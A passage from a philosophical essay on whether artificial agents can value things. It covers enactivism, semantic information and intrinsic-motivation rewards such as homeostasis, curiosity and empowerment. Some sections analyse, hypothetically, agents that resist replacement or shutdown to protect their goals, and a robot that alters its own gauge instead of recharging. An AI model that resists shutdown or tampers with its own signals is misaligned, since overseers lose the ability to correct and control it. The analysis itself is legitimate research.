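Froese and Ziemke treat both conditions as requirements for AI and derive a design principle from each. A system needs constitutive autonomy to have goals of its own, and adaptivity for its surroundings to mean anything to it. A designer who accepts these requirements has to create conditions in which an agent generates and regulates itself, rather than build it from the outside and then install its values. Froese and Ziemke admit that designing a machine with a full metabolism is impractical and perhaps impossible, and they leave open whether metabolism is the only way for a system to exist through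 its own activity.

### The candle flame

A candle flame satisfies the first three steps. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, turns to vapour and burns, producing more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. If the burning stops, it doesn't start again by itself. Still air helps the flame keep burning, while wind can put it out, regardless of what any observer wants. If the first three steps are enough to establish the fourth, then wind is bad for the flame by the flame's own standard, which hardly anyone believes.

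Adaptivity seems to exclude the flame, which does nothing to protect itself when the wind blows. But suppose the heat of a lantern's flame drives a small generator, which powers a sensor and a motor. When the flame begins to go out, the motor lowers a glass screen. The lantern detects that the flame is approaching its limit and brings it back. It still doesn't seem that the flame ought to stay alight, except for the sake of somebody reading by it. An enactivist can correctly point out that the lantern isn't constitutively autonomous, because the flame didn't make the screen or the motor, and both would survive if it went out. But it's hard to see why making them too would turn the flame's tendency to keep burning into a standard it could fail to meet.

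A standard can be one that an observer applies to a system, or one that applies to the system from its own point of view. Anyone can judge events by whether they help something persist, and by that measure the tide is bad for a sandcastle. But Step 4 needs the second kind of standard, and facts about what makes the system last don't obviously supply one. They don't even show that persistence is the right measure. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, which is bad if the measure is the survival of the individual fish but good if it is reproduction. Kant, whom Froese and Ziemke count as a forerunner, thought that a tree produces itself both as an individual and as a species, so his account doesn't settle which measure is right either.

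Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that a meaningful point of view does not strictly follow from precarious existence. They want readers to judge the step by how coherent a theory it makes possible. Following the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, they also argue from experience that, because we find the world meaningful and perceive other animals as agents too, it is reasonable to think that their surroundings mean something to them. This argument is more convincing for dogs than for bacteria. But dogs have both a metabolism and a brain, so meeting one doesn't show which of these makes things matter to it.

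Some theorists of self-production reject step 4. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach with the original theory of autopoiesis, as Humberto Maturana continued to develop it, and finds that the two differ on whether purpose and valuation belong in a description of living things. Maturana thought purpose and valuation belong to the observer's description, not to the workings of the cell. So one can accept his whole account of how a cell makes itself without accepting that anything is good or bad for the cell.

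The flame is a problem only for the claim that precariousness is enough to give a system a standard. Froese and Ziemke hold that constitutive autonomy is *necessary* for having goals of one's own. The four steps don't establish that, even if all four are sound, because they describe only one way to get a standard. An opponent can accept that bacteria get a standard this way and still think that a machine might get one in some other way.

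### How much does it need to know?

The physicists Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to calculate which of a system's information about its surroundings matters for its survival. They begin with a viability function $V$, which measures the degree to which the system still exists, and define it as the negative of the system's entropy:

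$V = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$. $V$ falls as the probability spreads more widely over different states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a body's atoms could be arranged are living ones. According to one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ to one, so a bacterium whose atoms could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead.

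The next step is to scramble the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert break the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else alone, and compare what happens after a certain time with what would have happened anyway:

$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$

Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble within a year. Moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean has little effect on how many are still blowing an hour later. But if birds have stored food for the winter and someone moves them to a random part of the forest, many will starve because their memories no longer match where the food is.

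A forager with two places to look shows how the calculation works. The food is equally likely to be in either place, and the forager has time to visit only one before it starves. Suppose that while alive it is in one of 4 equally likely states, which is an entropy of 2 bits, and that when dead it is in one of 1,024, which is 10 bits. If it knows where the food is, it always eats, and $V = -2$. If somebody scrambles that knowledge, it starves half the time. The entropy is then 1 bit for the uncertainty about whether it is alive, plus the average of 2 and 10, which comes to 7. So

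$\Delta V = -2 - (-7) = 5 \text{ bits}$

A defective forager that knows where the food is but always goes to the other place would have $V = -10$ and so $\Delta V = -3$, which means it would do better knowing nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome negative values because they mean a system can misrepresent the world as well as represent it.

Not all of a system's information is useful in this way. They define *semantic information* as the smallest amount that must be left unscrambled to keep the system's viability unchanged. In their computer model, food appears in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle with exact information about the food's location. That takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can immediately reach food in any of the three middle places, so it only needs enough information to distinguish between food at the left end, at the right end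 and somewhere in between. This semantic information is about 1.37 bits. Scrambling all the agent's information about the food lowers its viability by about 22.1 bits. In principle, the work needed to acquire a bit of information could instead have lowered the agent's entropy by one bit, so the information adds about 9.5 times as much viability as the minimum work needed to acquire it could have added directly.

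This theory distinguishes the flame from the forager regardless of whether either makes its own parts. A flame moved to another candle in equally still air would burn just as well, so, like a hurricane, it has very little information that matters to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more of this semantic information a physical system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. The vacuum cleaner would then be slightly autonomous if it has sensors that detect the edge of a staircase, because some of these machines would fall downstairs and break if somebody scrambled the sensors' readings.

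The vacuum cleaner's knowledge of where its dock is counts as semantic information if viability means continuing to run, but not if it means remaining in one piece. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, and that negative entropy doesn't measure whether a system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They defend negative entropy on the grounds that it applies to every physical system, whereas ordinary measures of success apply only to particular tasks. They add that it may be possible to derive a viability function from the way a system behaves over time. But nobody has yet done this in general, so their theory doesn't show that the standard of viability belongs to the system and not to an observer.

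A system can also survive because its surroundings contain information about it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Similarly, a program may keep running because technicians get an alert whenever its server overheats, in which case the technicians, not the program, have the information that keeps it running.

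### Goals that came from somebody else

A simpler reason to think that a machine values nothing is that its goals come from its designer. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that present AI systems only appear to pursue goals, because they optimise objectives that somebody specified in advance. It contrasts these systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

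But natural selection gave the bacterium its goal, just as it gave us hunger and fear, and we didn't choose these any more than a machine chooses its objective. Unlike evolution, a designer has intentions. But so do parents who have a child so that somebody will take over the farm, and the child can still grow up to have goals of her own. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore a system's history, partly so that their theory applies to designed organisms.

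Where a goal came from, what keeps it in place now, and whether the agent can revise it are separate questions. The bacterium and the vacuum cleaner both got their goals from elsewhere, and neither can revise them. But the bacterium would not exist if its ancestors had not pursued food, and it will die if it stops pursuing food itself. The vacuum cleaner's instructions stay in its memory because nobody has overwritten them, and the memory would hold instructions to spread dirt just as well. The enactive argument depends on this difference, which has nothing to do with whether there was a designer.

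Formosa and colleagues require a fully autonomous agent to set its own goals, choose between worthwhile options, and reflect on its values and change them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that autonomy involves wanting things and also wanting to have those wants. Others reply that this isn't enough, since an oppressive upbringing can teach people to approve of desires that keep them oppressed. Formosa and colleagues think that AI systems resemble people with such an upbringing, because training imposes "values" on these systems that they can't critically revise.

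People who grow up under oppression do value things, even if those values are not fully their own. So if the comparison with them is accurate, AI systems already have something like values but lack self-government. People are also limited in how far they can revise their values, because they can usually criticise one value only by appealing to other values. As Farnsworth argues, no system chooses its highest goal. An agent can therefore be self-governing without having chosen everything it cares about, but it does need some way to revise the goals that others gave it.

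Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, separate two questions that the designer objection tends to combine, namely whether an agent can judge its own success and whether the criteria for success come from the agent. A program that learned to label pictures from examples can neither judge its success nor supply the criteria, because it needs somebody to tell it when a label is wrong. A control system like the thermostat can measure at every moment how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learning system can also judge a whole course of action by its results. For instance, it can learn that a detour to the charging dock was worthwhile although it delayed the cleaning. But the criteria still come from outside, through the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton think that some research on self-generated rewards has made the criteria more agent-centred, but that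 no artificial system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, so he has no obvious motive to understate its achievements. He and Rafiee group language models with the picture-labelling program because these models learn by imitating human text and rely on others to evaluate their output. This is probably too harsh, since reinforcement learning and built-in self-checking give many of these models some ability to judge their own success, though neither changes where the criteria for success come from.

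Rafiee and Sutton also ask what a self-maintaining artificial agent would maintain, and suggest its battery, its hardware or what it has learned. The answer matters a great deal for software, because moving a program to a new server and scrapping the old one preserves everything the program has learned but none of its hardware. An enactivist who wants to give a program something to lose must first decide which of these losses would count as the program losing itself.

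### Survival as an end and as a means

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, because a machine that no longer exists can't pursue its goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly observe that a system almost always has to stay in existence to do well at anything else over time. A machine could therefore defend itself vigorously while valuing its survival only as a means to its goal.

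Suppose a cleaning agent expects to keep 90% of a flat clean, and its owner is thinking of replacing it with a newer model that would keep a fraction $c$ of the flat clean. Let $w$ be the extra value the agent puts on its own survival for its own sake. It will resist being replaced if

$0.90 + w > c$

An agent that cares only about the floor ($w = 0$) will resist a replacement that would clean 60% of the flat but accept one that would clean 95%. An agent with $w = 0.1$ will resist both. We therefore can't tell from an agent's resistance to the worse cleaner whether it values survival as an end. Researchers who test language models for self-preserving behaviour have the same problem, and the informative cases are those in which the task would go at least as well without the model.

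Valuing survival as an end in this sense also differs from what Jonas had in mind. His organism has something at stake because of what would happen to it if it stopped acting, whether or not anything inside it represents survival as valuable. A programmer can set $w$ to any number, including a negative one, and the program would still run on the same durable hardware. Martin and colleagues' ideal agent likewise sought or avoided death depending on where someone had set the zero of its reward scale.

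Premise 3 requires only that the agent value some state of affairs, such as a clean floor. People can also value things more than their own lives, as when a parent runs into a burning house to save a child. An enactivist can say that such values grew out of a more basic concern with staying alive, and perhaps ours did. But that would be a fact about our history, and the reply to the designer objection was that where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is now.

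### Whose frame?

According to step 3 of the enactive argument, an observer doesn't decide what is good or bad for a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, deny that anything about agency is independent of observers in this way. They use Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, count adaptivity separately from having a goal, and argue that nobody can apply any of these conditions without first adopting a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about what to count as what.

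The first choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and the world. When a person uses a stick to feel her way, the stick can count as part of her or as part of the world. In a learning program, the agent might include the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can affect which behaviour is best for the agent. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes, since the same process may contain an agent under one choice and none under another.

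Goals are no easier to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. One could say, for example, that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically in research that tries to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward that is always 0 makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything the system might do. Adaptivity also depends on what one counts as a change. A thermostat is adaptive if one counts its different responses to different temperatures, but not if one considers that it always responds to a given temperature in the same way.

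Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from its being a choice. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but once one has chosen the platform, the speed is fixed. Abel and colleagues consider choosing the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest drawing the boundary where it gives the system the most semantic information. A line through the middle of a bacterium would probably do badly by either rule. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't settle which of their measures to maximise, however, so somebody would still have to choose one.

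The result about rewards is also less worrying than it looks, because it concerns behaviour that we observe without intervening. Abel and colleagues note that interventions can narrow down the possible goals. If you put a wall in front of the rock, it stops, whereas a hungry animal will look for a way round. If you turn the dial on a working thermostat, the room gets warmer or cooler, but a broken one that always heats the room to 20 degrees will still do so. People can agree on what happened in these tests even if they disagree about whether to call any of it a goal.

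Functionalists need a frame too, since they have to say where a software agent ends and what counts as pursuing a goal. But frame-dependence is a bigger problem for the enactivists, who claimed that their standard needs no observer. They could make the weaker claim that poison destroys a bacterium in any frame in which the bacterium appears as a single thing. This is probably true, but it doesn't distinguish the bacterium from a vacuum cleaner, which a fall down the stairs can destroy.

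## How are motives built into artificial agents?

A robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for every patch of dirt gets its criterion of success from whoever wrote the scoring rule. Rafiee and Sutton thought that research on self-generated rewards had at least moved such criteria closer to the agent. These rewards depend on facts about the agent, such as the state of its battery, how much it is learning, or how much it can control. They affect what the machine does when nobody has given it a task and what it does to stay in existence, but they don't settle whether the motive is its own.

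### For its own sake

In psychology, *intrinsic motivation* means doing something for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano because she enjoys it, rather than only for a fee, is intrinsically motivated. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who founded self-determination theory, traced this motivation to innate needs for competence and self-determination. In their account, the reward is an experience, such as feeling effective.

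In machine learning, intrinsic motivation means learning from a reward that the agent computes from its own states and experience. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. Neither definition requires the agent to enjoy anything, and whether a reward signal resembles a feeling is a separate question.

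The two definitions of intrinsic motivation classify thirst differently. Psychologists wouldn't normally call drinking to relieve thirst intrinsically motivated, but a robot that rewards itself for filling its own water tank meets the machine-learning definition. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan's 2007 typology classifies such cases by where the agent computes the reward and what the reward depends on. Hunger is *internal* because the body generates it, but *extrinsic* because it concerns one particular thing, food. A reward is intrinsic in their sense only if it depends on how the agent's experience compares with its own knowledge or skill, whatever the experience is about.

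Researchers do not yet agree on whether to call homeostasis an intrinsic or extrinsic motivation. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, relate rewards for bodily balance to intrinsic motivation because the agent computes both internally, but *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* classifies homeostasis as extrinsic.

The meanings also differ in the effect of adding and then removing an external reward. In 1971 Deci reported that students he had paid to solve puzzles lost some of their interest in the puzzles once the payments stopped. A learning program usually adds its external and internal rewards together. If the designer removes the external reward, the program will eventually return to whatever its internal reward favours, without the loss of interest Deci reported.

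Even within psychology, "competence" has several meanings. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, found at least three in Deci and Ryan's main books: effectance, which means seeing that one's action has an effect, even an unintended one; performing a task well; and growth in one's abilities. The common questionnaires mostly measure task performance, and across the three they examined, only one item is about learning new skills. An engineer who wants to build in a need for competence has to choose between these meanings, and the choices lead to quite different machines.

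### Hunger as a number

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull argued that bodily needs give rise to drives, and that animals repeat whatever reduces them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. Let $h_i$ be an internal variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, and $h_i^*$ its set point. The drive $D$ measures how far the whole internal state is from its set points, and the reward $r$ is the fall in drive:

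$D = \left( \sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n} \right)^{1/m} \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ fix the shape of the drive. Suppose there is one variable with a set point of 100, and the drive is the squared distance from it. A meal that adds 20 then earns a different reward depending on how hungry the agent is:

- at 60, $40^2 - 20^2 = 1{,}200$
- at 90, $10^2 - 10^2 = 0$, because the meal overshoots by as much as the agent was short
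- at 100, $0^2 - 20^2 = -400$

Here the agent stops eating when it has had enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer might give every meal the same number of points, and the agent would keep eating as long as there was food.

The squared distance also makes the agent risk-averse. At 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 earns a reward of 1,200. An even chance of a meal of 40 or nothing supplies the same amount of food on average, but its average reward is only 800, because the agent returns to the set point and earns 1,600 only half the time.

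When an agent has several needs, the formula for its drive determines whether they compete. If $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an agent that is short of food by $x$ and of water by $y$ has the drive $\sqrt{x^4 + y^4}$. When it has enough water, the drive is $x^2$, and the meal at 60 is still worth 1,200. But if it is also 40 units short of water, the same meal is worth only about 613. Keramati and Gutkin chose this family of formulas partly because animals behave this way. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

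They also proved that maximising this reward amounts to keeping the internal state as close as possible to its set points, but only if the agent discounts later rewards. If time passes in equal steps and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the total reward over an unlimited life is

$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the agent can increase the total only by reducing its later drives. Without discounting, the drives between the start and the end cancel out, so an agent that starved for a week and then ate its fill would get the same total reward as one that ate every day.

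Because the agent maximises reward over time, it can learn to act before a need arises, whereas a thermostat turns on the heat only once the room is cold. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. The animals' temperature fell clearly on the first day, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent could warm itself when it received the signal or do nothing, and it learned to warm itself because this kept its temperature closer to the set point overall.

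An animal usually can't tell how a meal has affected its body until later, so the model bases reward on an estimate of that effect from taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck at a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not at one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes of sugar but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the link between reward and stability holds only if the estimates are accurate on average. A faulty battery gauge would mislead a robot as saccharin misleads an animal, and a robot that could alter its gauge might do that instead of recharging.

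### What the reward leaves out

In a very simple world, an agent of this kind could reach its set points and never act again. Living bodies use energy even at rest, so they have to keep looking for food, which is rarely within reach. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues built this need into a simulation published in 2024. According to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, an agent that learned only by optimising its internal state also learned to coordinate the movement of its whole body, although it was never rewarded for moving. The work included agents that issued continuous motor commands and received images among their inputs.

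Such an agent may also keep learning. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents can keep acquiring new behaviours when they learn only from information about their bodies and from internal motivation. How much they learn presumably depends on their environment, since an agent whose needs are easily met has little reason to learn more.

Keramati and Gutkin also tested whether a simulated agent that starts out knowing nothing would kill itself while learning. It began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. Each step away from the set point increased its drive and was therefore punished, which made the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. The staircase is a different kind of danger for the vacuum cleaner, because the battery may be full until the machine falls.

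Homeostatic reward can fail to discourage sudden death. Martin and colleagues showed that a reward-maximising agent treats death as a state in which every later reward is 0. When the reward is the fall in drive, the total is the same as if the agent's internal state had been frozen for ever at the moment of death. An agent that dies starving therefore does as badly as one that stays starving for ever, so a starving agent has good reason to look for food. But an agent that dies at its set point does as well as one that stays there for ever, which no living agent can do.

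Suppose an agent's level repeatedly falls from 100 to 90 and returns to 100 with the next meal. Each drop gives a reward of −100 and each meal a reward of 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round has a value of $-100 + 0.9 \times 100 = -10$, and an endless series of rounds has a value of about −53. Driving down the stairs with a full battery has a value of 0, so an agent that correctly estimated these values would choose the stairs.

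Penalising the agent at every step by the size of its drive would be worse, because its rewards would all be negative or zero and dying would end the penalty, however hungry it was. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared different definitions of the reward in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* and found that the difference in drive performed best. A designer can also deal with the stairs by treating damage as another internal variable, so that a fall counts as a huge deviation. The agent will then avoid the stairs, but only because the designer anticipated falls.

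### Curiosity and the noisy screen

A robot with a charged battery and no other needs has no reason to explore the next room, although it may need to know later what is there. Jürgen Schmidhuber began working in the 1990s on rewards that would make such a machine curious. The simplest one uses a model that predicts what the agent will sense after each action, and rewards the agent for the size of the model's error:

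$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert$

Here $f(s_t, a_t)$ is the prediction and $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent senses. The agent gets almost no reward in a place it knows well, so it moves on.

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors may never move on from a television showing static. No amount of experience makes the next pattern predictable, so the error remains large and the agent keeps watching. A reward for learning progress avoids this in principle, because it rewards the agent for reducing its error. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's error in predicting how a sticky door behaves falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. Its learning progress is 4, then 2, then 1, so the door becomes less rewarding as the robot learns to predict it. If its error in predicting the static stays at 8, it makes no progress and receives no reward for watching.

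Learning progress also gives engineers a way to build in something like the preference for optimal challenge that Deci and Ryan think people have. An agent makes no progress on tasks it has mastered or on tasks far beyond its ability. Deterding and colleagues point out that optimal challenge doesn't fit every meaning of competence, since a person can perform very easy tasks well. It best fits growth in ability, which is roughly what learning progress measures.

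Belikov suggests a shortcut for measuring progress that compares the model's error on an observation just before and just after learning from it. But a model that has just trained on a pattern of static will usually predict that pattern a little better, even if it is no better at predicting the next one, so the agent could earn a small reward from static indefinitely. Measuring the error on new observations would prevent this but would take more data.

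Another remedy is to hide the noise from the agent. A second model learns to infer each action from what the agent sensed before and after it. The features this model uses tend to describe things the agent can affect, so a curiosity reward based on them excludes the static. Belikov calls this an easy workaround, but it becomes less reliable if the agent can pick up the remote control, because the agent can then change the channel itself and may still be unable to predict what comes on.

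Information gain, a related reward, is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the state of the world. Most noise reduces it very little, but each throw of a fair die settles which of six faces is up, a gain of $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. An agent with this reward could keep throwing the die for ever.

These rewards can make the agent look after itself only as a means to getting more reward. Death ends its learning, so a curious agent that foresees its death has a reason to avoid it. But prediction errors are largest where the agent knows least. A vacuum cleaner that has never fallen downstairs can't predict what falling would be like, so curiosity could lead it to fall.

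Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes the opposite reward, given for avoiding surprise. The argument is that games may need curious agents because little happens in them by itself, whereas the real world supplies plenty of novelty, so the challenge is to remain stable. In one example, an agent disturbed by random weather can reduce the disturbance by building a house. Keramati and Gutkin's drive can similarly be interpreted as how improbable it is to find an organism in its present internal state. A reward for avoiding surprise suits an agent whose surroundings often disturb it, but in a quiet flat, a vacuum cleaner could get this reward by facing the wall instead of cleaning.

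### Keeping options open

Empowerment is a reward for being able to make a difference. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the greatest mutual information between an agent's action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it:

$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. $H(S' \mid s)$ is the uncertainty about what will happen next from state $s$, and $H(S' \mid A, s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is high when many things could happen next and the agent's choice determines which one does. Static on a screen adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent's actions do not affect it.

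Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the open, its five actions have five different results, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so those moves have the same result as staying. That leaves three different results, and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Once the agent is dead, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0.

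In the corner, an agent that chose among its five actions with equal probability would stay put three times out of five, and the information would be only about 1.37 bits. The formula uses the maximum, 1.58 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing actions so that all three results are equally likely. Empowerment therefore describes what the agent could do from a given square, regardless of what it is doing.

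This difference matters in practice because a learning agent is usually rewarded for the information in its actual behaviour. Suppose one of the five squares within the agent's reach is the top of the stairs, from which it would fall. To get the full 2.32 bits, it would have to choose the stairs one time in five. If it chose only among the four safe squares, it would get 2 bits now and could keep collecting rewards. An agent that gives enough weight to the future will accept the smaller reward or move away from the edge.

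Looking further ahead also changes the values. In two steps the agent can reach 13 squares from the open (about 3.7 bits) but only 6 from the corner (about 2.6 bits). Belikov describes a case in which looking one step ahead misses all of an agent's influence. The agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, then sees a 1 if its choices differed and a 0 if they were the same. If it doesn't remember its first choice, neither choice alone helps it predict the result, so measuring its influence one action at a time gives zero. Together, the two choices determine the result completely, giving the agent 1 bit of influence.

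Empowerment comes closest to giving an agent a general reason to stay alive. It motivates the agent to keep its options open, so the designer doesn't have to list dangers such as falls, fires and flat batteries, which all reduce those options. Kiefer treats empowerment as a central example of lifelike motivation because it keeps an agent's situation varied and under control. However, he wouldn't accept that a digital agent computing empowerment had any motives.

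But the formula doesn't distinguish between important and trivial effects. If the vacuum cleaner could set a dial to any of 1,000 positions in one step, the dial would give it about 10 bits, more than four times as much as a clear floor. It might well spend all its time turning the dial. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it with people's enjoyment of video games. Two agents can get a similar result by exchanging messages. If each reliably returns a distinct reply to every letter the other sends, an alphabet of 26 letters gives each of them about 4.7 bits per message, even if the messages mean nothing.

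Robert White, the psychologist from whom Deci and Ryan took the idea of effectance, wrote that it fades once a situation offers no new possibilities. People get bored with a dial. Empowerment doesn't fade this way because it measures only how much influence the agent has, regardless of how often the agent has used it. Adding a reward for learning progress might help, since the agent would soon have nothing left to learn from the dial. But somebody would have to set that reward high enough to outweigh the dial's 10 bits of empowerment.

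### Letting a search choose the reward

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg suggested in 2010 that designers could search for a motive instead of inventing one. They separated the *fitness* of an agent, which measures how well its whole life went, from the *reward* that it learns from. Let $F(h)$ be the fitness of a life history $h$. The search tries many reward functions $r$ from a set $R$, lets agents live and learn with each one, and keeps the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

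$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r \right]$

A reward other than fitness itself may serve an agent's fitness better, because real agents have short lives and learn slowly. Fitness would be the best reward for an agent that could work out the best behaviour perfectly. In one experiment, fitness depended only on how much an agent ate, and the boxes in its world contained no food for the first half of its life. A search over possible reward functions found one that rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. An agent with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, which looked like play, and so could get at the food when it appeared.

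This resembles what evolution seems to have done with animals. A young cat chases string, which has no food value, and develops hunting skills that are useful later. Keramati and Gutkin similarly suggest that evolution may have fixed the set points and the shape of the drive in their theory. The agent's reward is then internal, but something outside the agent determined what it would be.

Evolved rewards fail when the world changes. If the boxes moved to another room that the agent had no reason to enter, its reward for opening them would be useless. The search is also slow, because testing a single reward function takes many complete lifetimes. And it finds rewards that promote survival only if survival raises fitness. If fitness were the area cleaned in one day, the selected reward might make the vacuum cleaner work so hard that it broke down that evening.

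### Who sets the dials

All four methods leave important choices to people.

| Method | What the agent does about its survival | How it fails | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward | Keeps certain internal variables near their set points | Ignores dangers that affect none of those variables | The variables, the set points and the shape of the drive |
| Curiosity | Protects itself only in order to go on learning | Watches noise or takes risks to see what happens | The predictive model and what it has to predict |
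| Empowerment | Avoids states in which its actions have no effect | Stays with anything easy to control | The actions, the states and how far ahead to look |
| Evolved reward | Whatever the winning reward favours | Keeps to a reward that no longer fits its world | The measure of fitness, the candidate rewards and the training worlds |

The differences are clearest when the owner wants to switch the machine off for good. An agent with only homeostatic rewards and a full battery has no reason to object, and by the arithmetic above it would do slightly better if switched off. A curious agent would object to losing the chance to learn more, but less strongly once it had learned most of what it could from its surroundings. An empowerment-maximiser would object most consistently, since being switched off leaves it with 0 bits of empowerment whatever it has already done. Whether an agent with an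 evolved reward would object depends on which reward the search found. These predictions assume that the agent can foresee what the switch does, which many learning agents can't.

The settings can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the choice of method does. An empowerment-maximiser that looks one step ahead won't react to a battery that will run out in an hour, because its wheels will work until then. A homeostatic agent would maintain a charge of 20% as reliably as one of 80% if 20% were the set point. Neither method lets the agent notice that a setting is bad.

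Researchers are now trying to combine these motives so that one corrects the failures of another. Belikov's research agenda, published in September 2026, argues that the agent alone probably can't solve the problem of camping on a toy. People who are hooked on video games still have to stop and eat, and he proposes to put agents in a similar position. In his planned environment, an agent's energy $e$ falls by the cost $c$ of each action $a$ and rises when it catches prey or finds food:

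$e_{t+1} = e_t - c(a_t) + \text{food}_t$

subject to a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum. Food brings no reward. But an agent with little energy moves weakly and erratically, so its actions have less predictable effects and its empowerment falls. If Belikov is right, the agent will learn to leave its toy, find food and return to play, as an animal does, without any reward for eating.

He hasn't yet reported results. In the agenda, he proposes to measure how much time agents spend on toys, how much energy they have when they begin to hunt, and how quickly they recover after running low. He also proposes a test with food that stays still, because an agent might chase moving prey out of curiosity and only appear to be feeding itself. A second test would remove the effect of energy on movement. An agent that was really regulating its energy should then lose its reason to eat.

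## Are feelings perceptions of value, and could a machine have a counterpart?

Belikov's agent would look for food because low energy makes its movements unreliable, whereas a hungry person looks for food because she feels hungry. Her hunger seems both to register that she needs food and to move her to get it. Premise 4 generalises from cases like hers to the claim that valuing requires something that registers value and moves the agent to act, as feelings do in animals. According to one influential theory, feelings register value because they are a kind of perception.

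### Fear and the colour red

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, fear presents a dog as dangerous much as sight presents a tomato as red. Anger presents a remark as an insult, and grief presents a death as a loss. Christine Tappolet, Sabine Döring and Jesse Prinz have each defended a version of this theory.

The perceptual theory is appealing partly because emotions can arise as quickly as perceptions do. A driver who sees a lorry swerve towards her is afraid before she has reasoned about it. Emotions, like perceptions, can also persist when they conflict with our beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in different directions, and one line looks longer even to somebody who has just measured both. Similarly, a nervous passenger may be terrified at take-off although she sincerely believes that flying is safe. If her fear were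 a judgement that flying is dangerous, she would be contradicting herself. On the perceptual theory, her fear is like the illusion in that flying can seem dangerous to her without her believing that it is.

The link between emotion and action also supports the theory, but less straightforwardly. Someone can believe that she ought to see a dentist and still not go until she becomes afraid of losing the tooth. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, holds that emotions lead people from believing they ought to do something to doing it. But seeing that a tomato is red doesn't get anyone to do anything. So if feelings are perceptions of value, they either are an unusual kind of perception or need something else to produce action.

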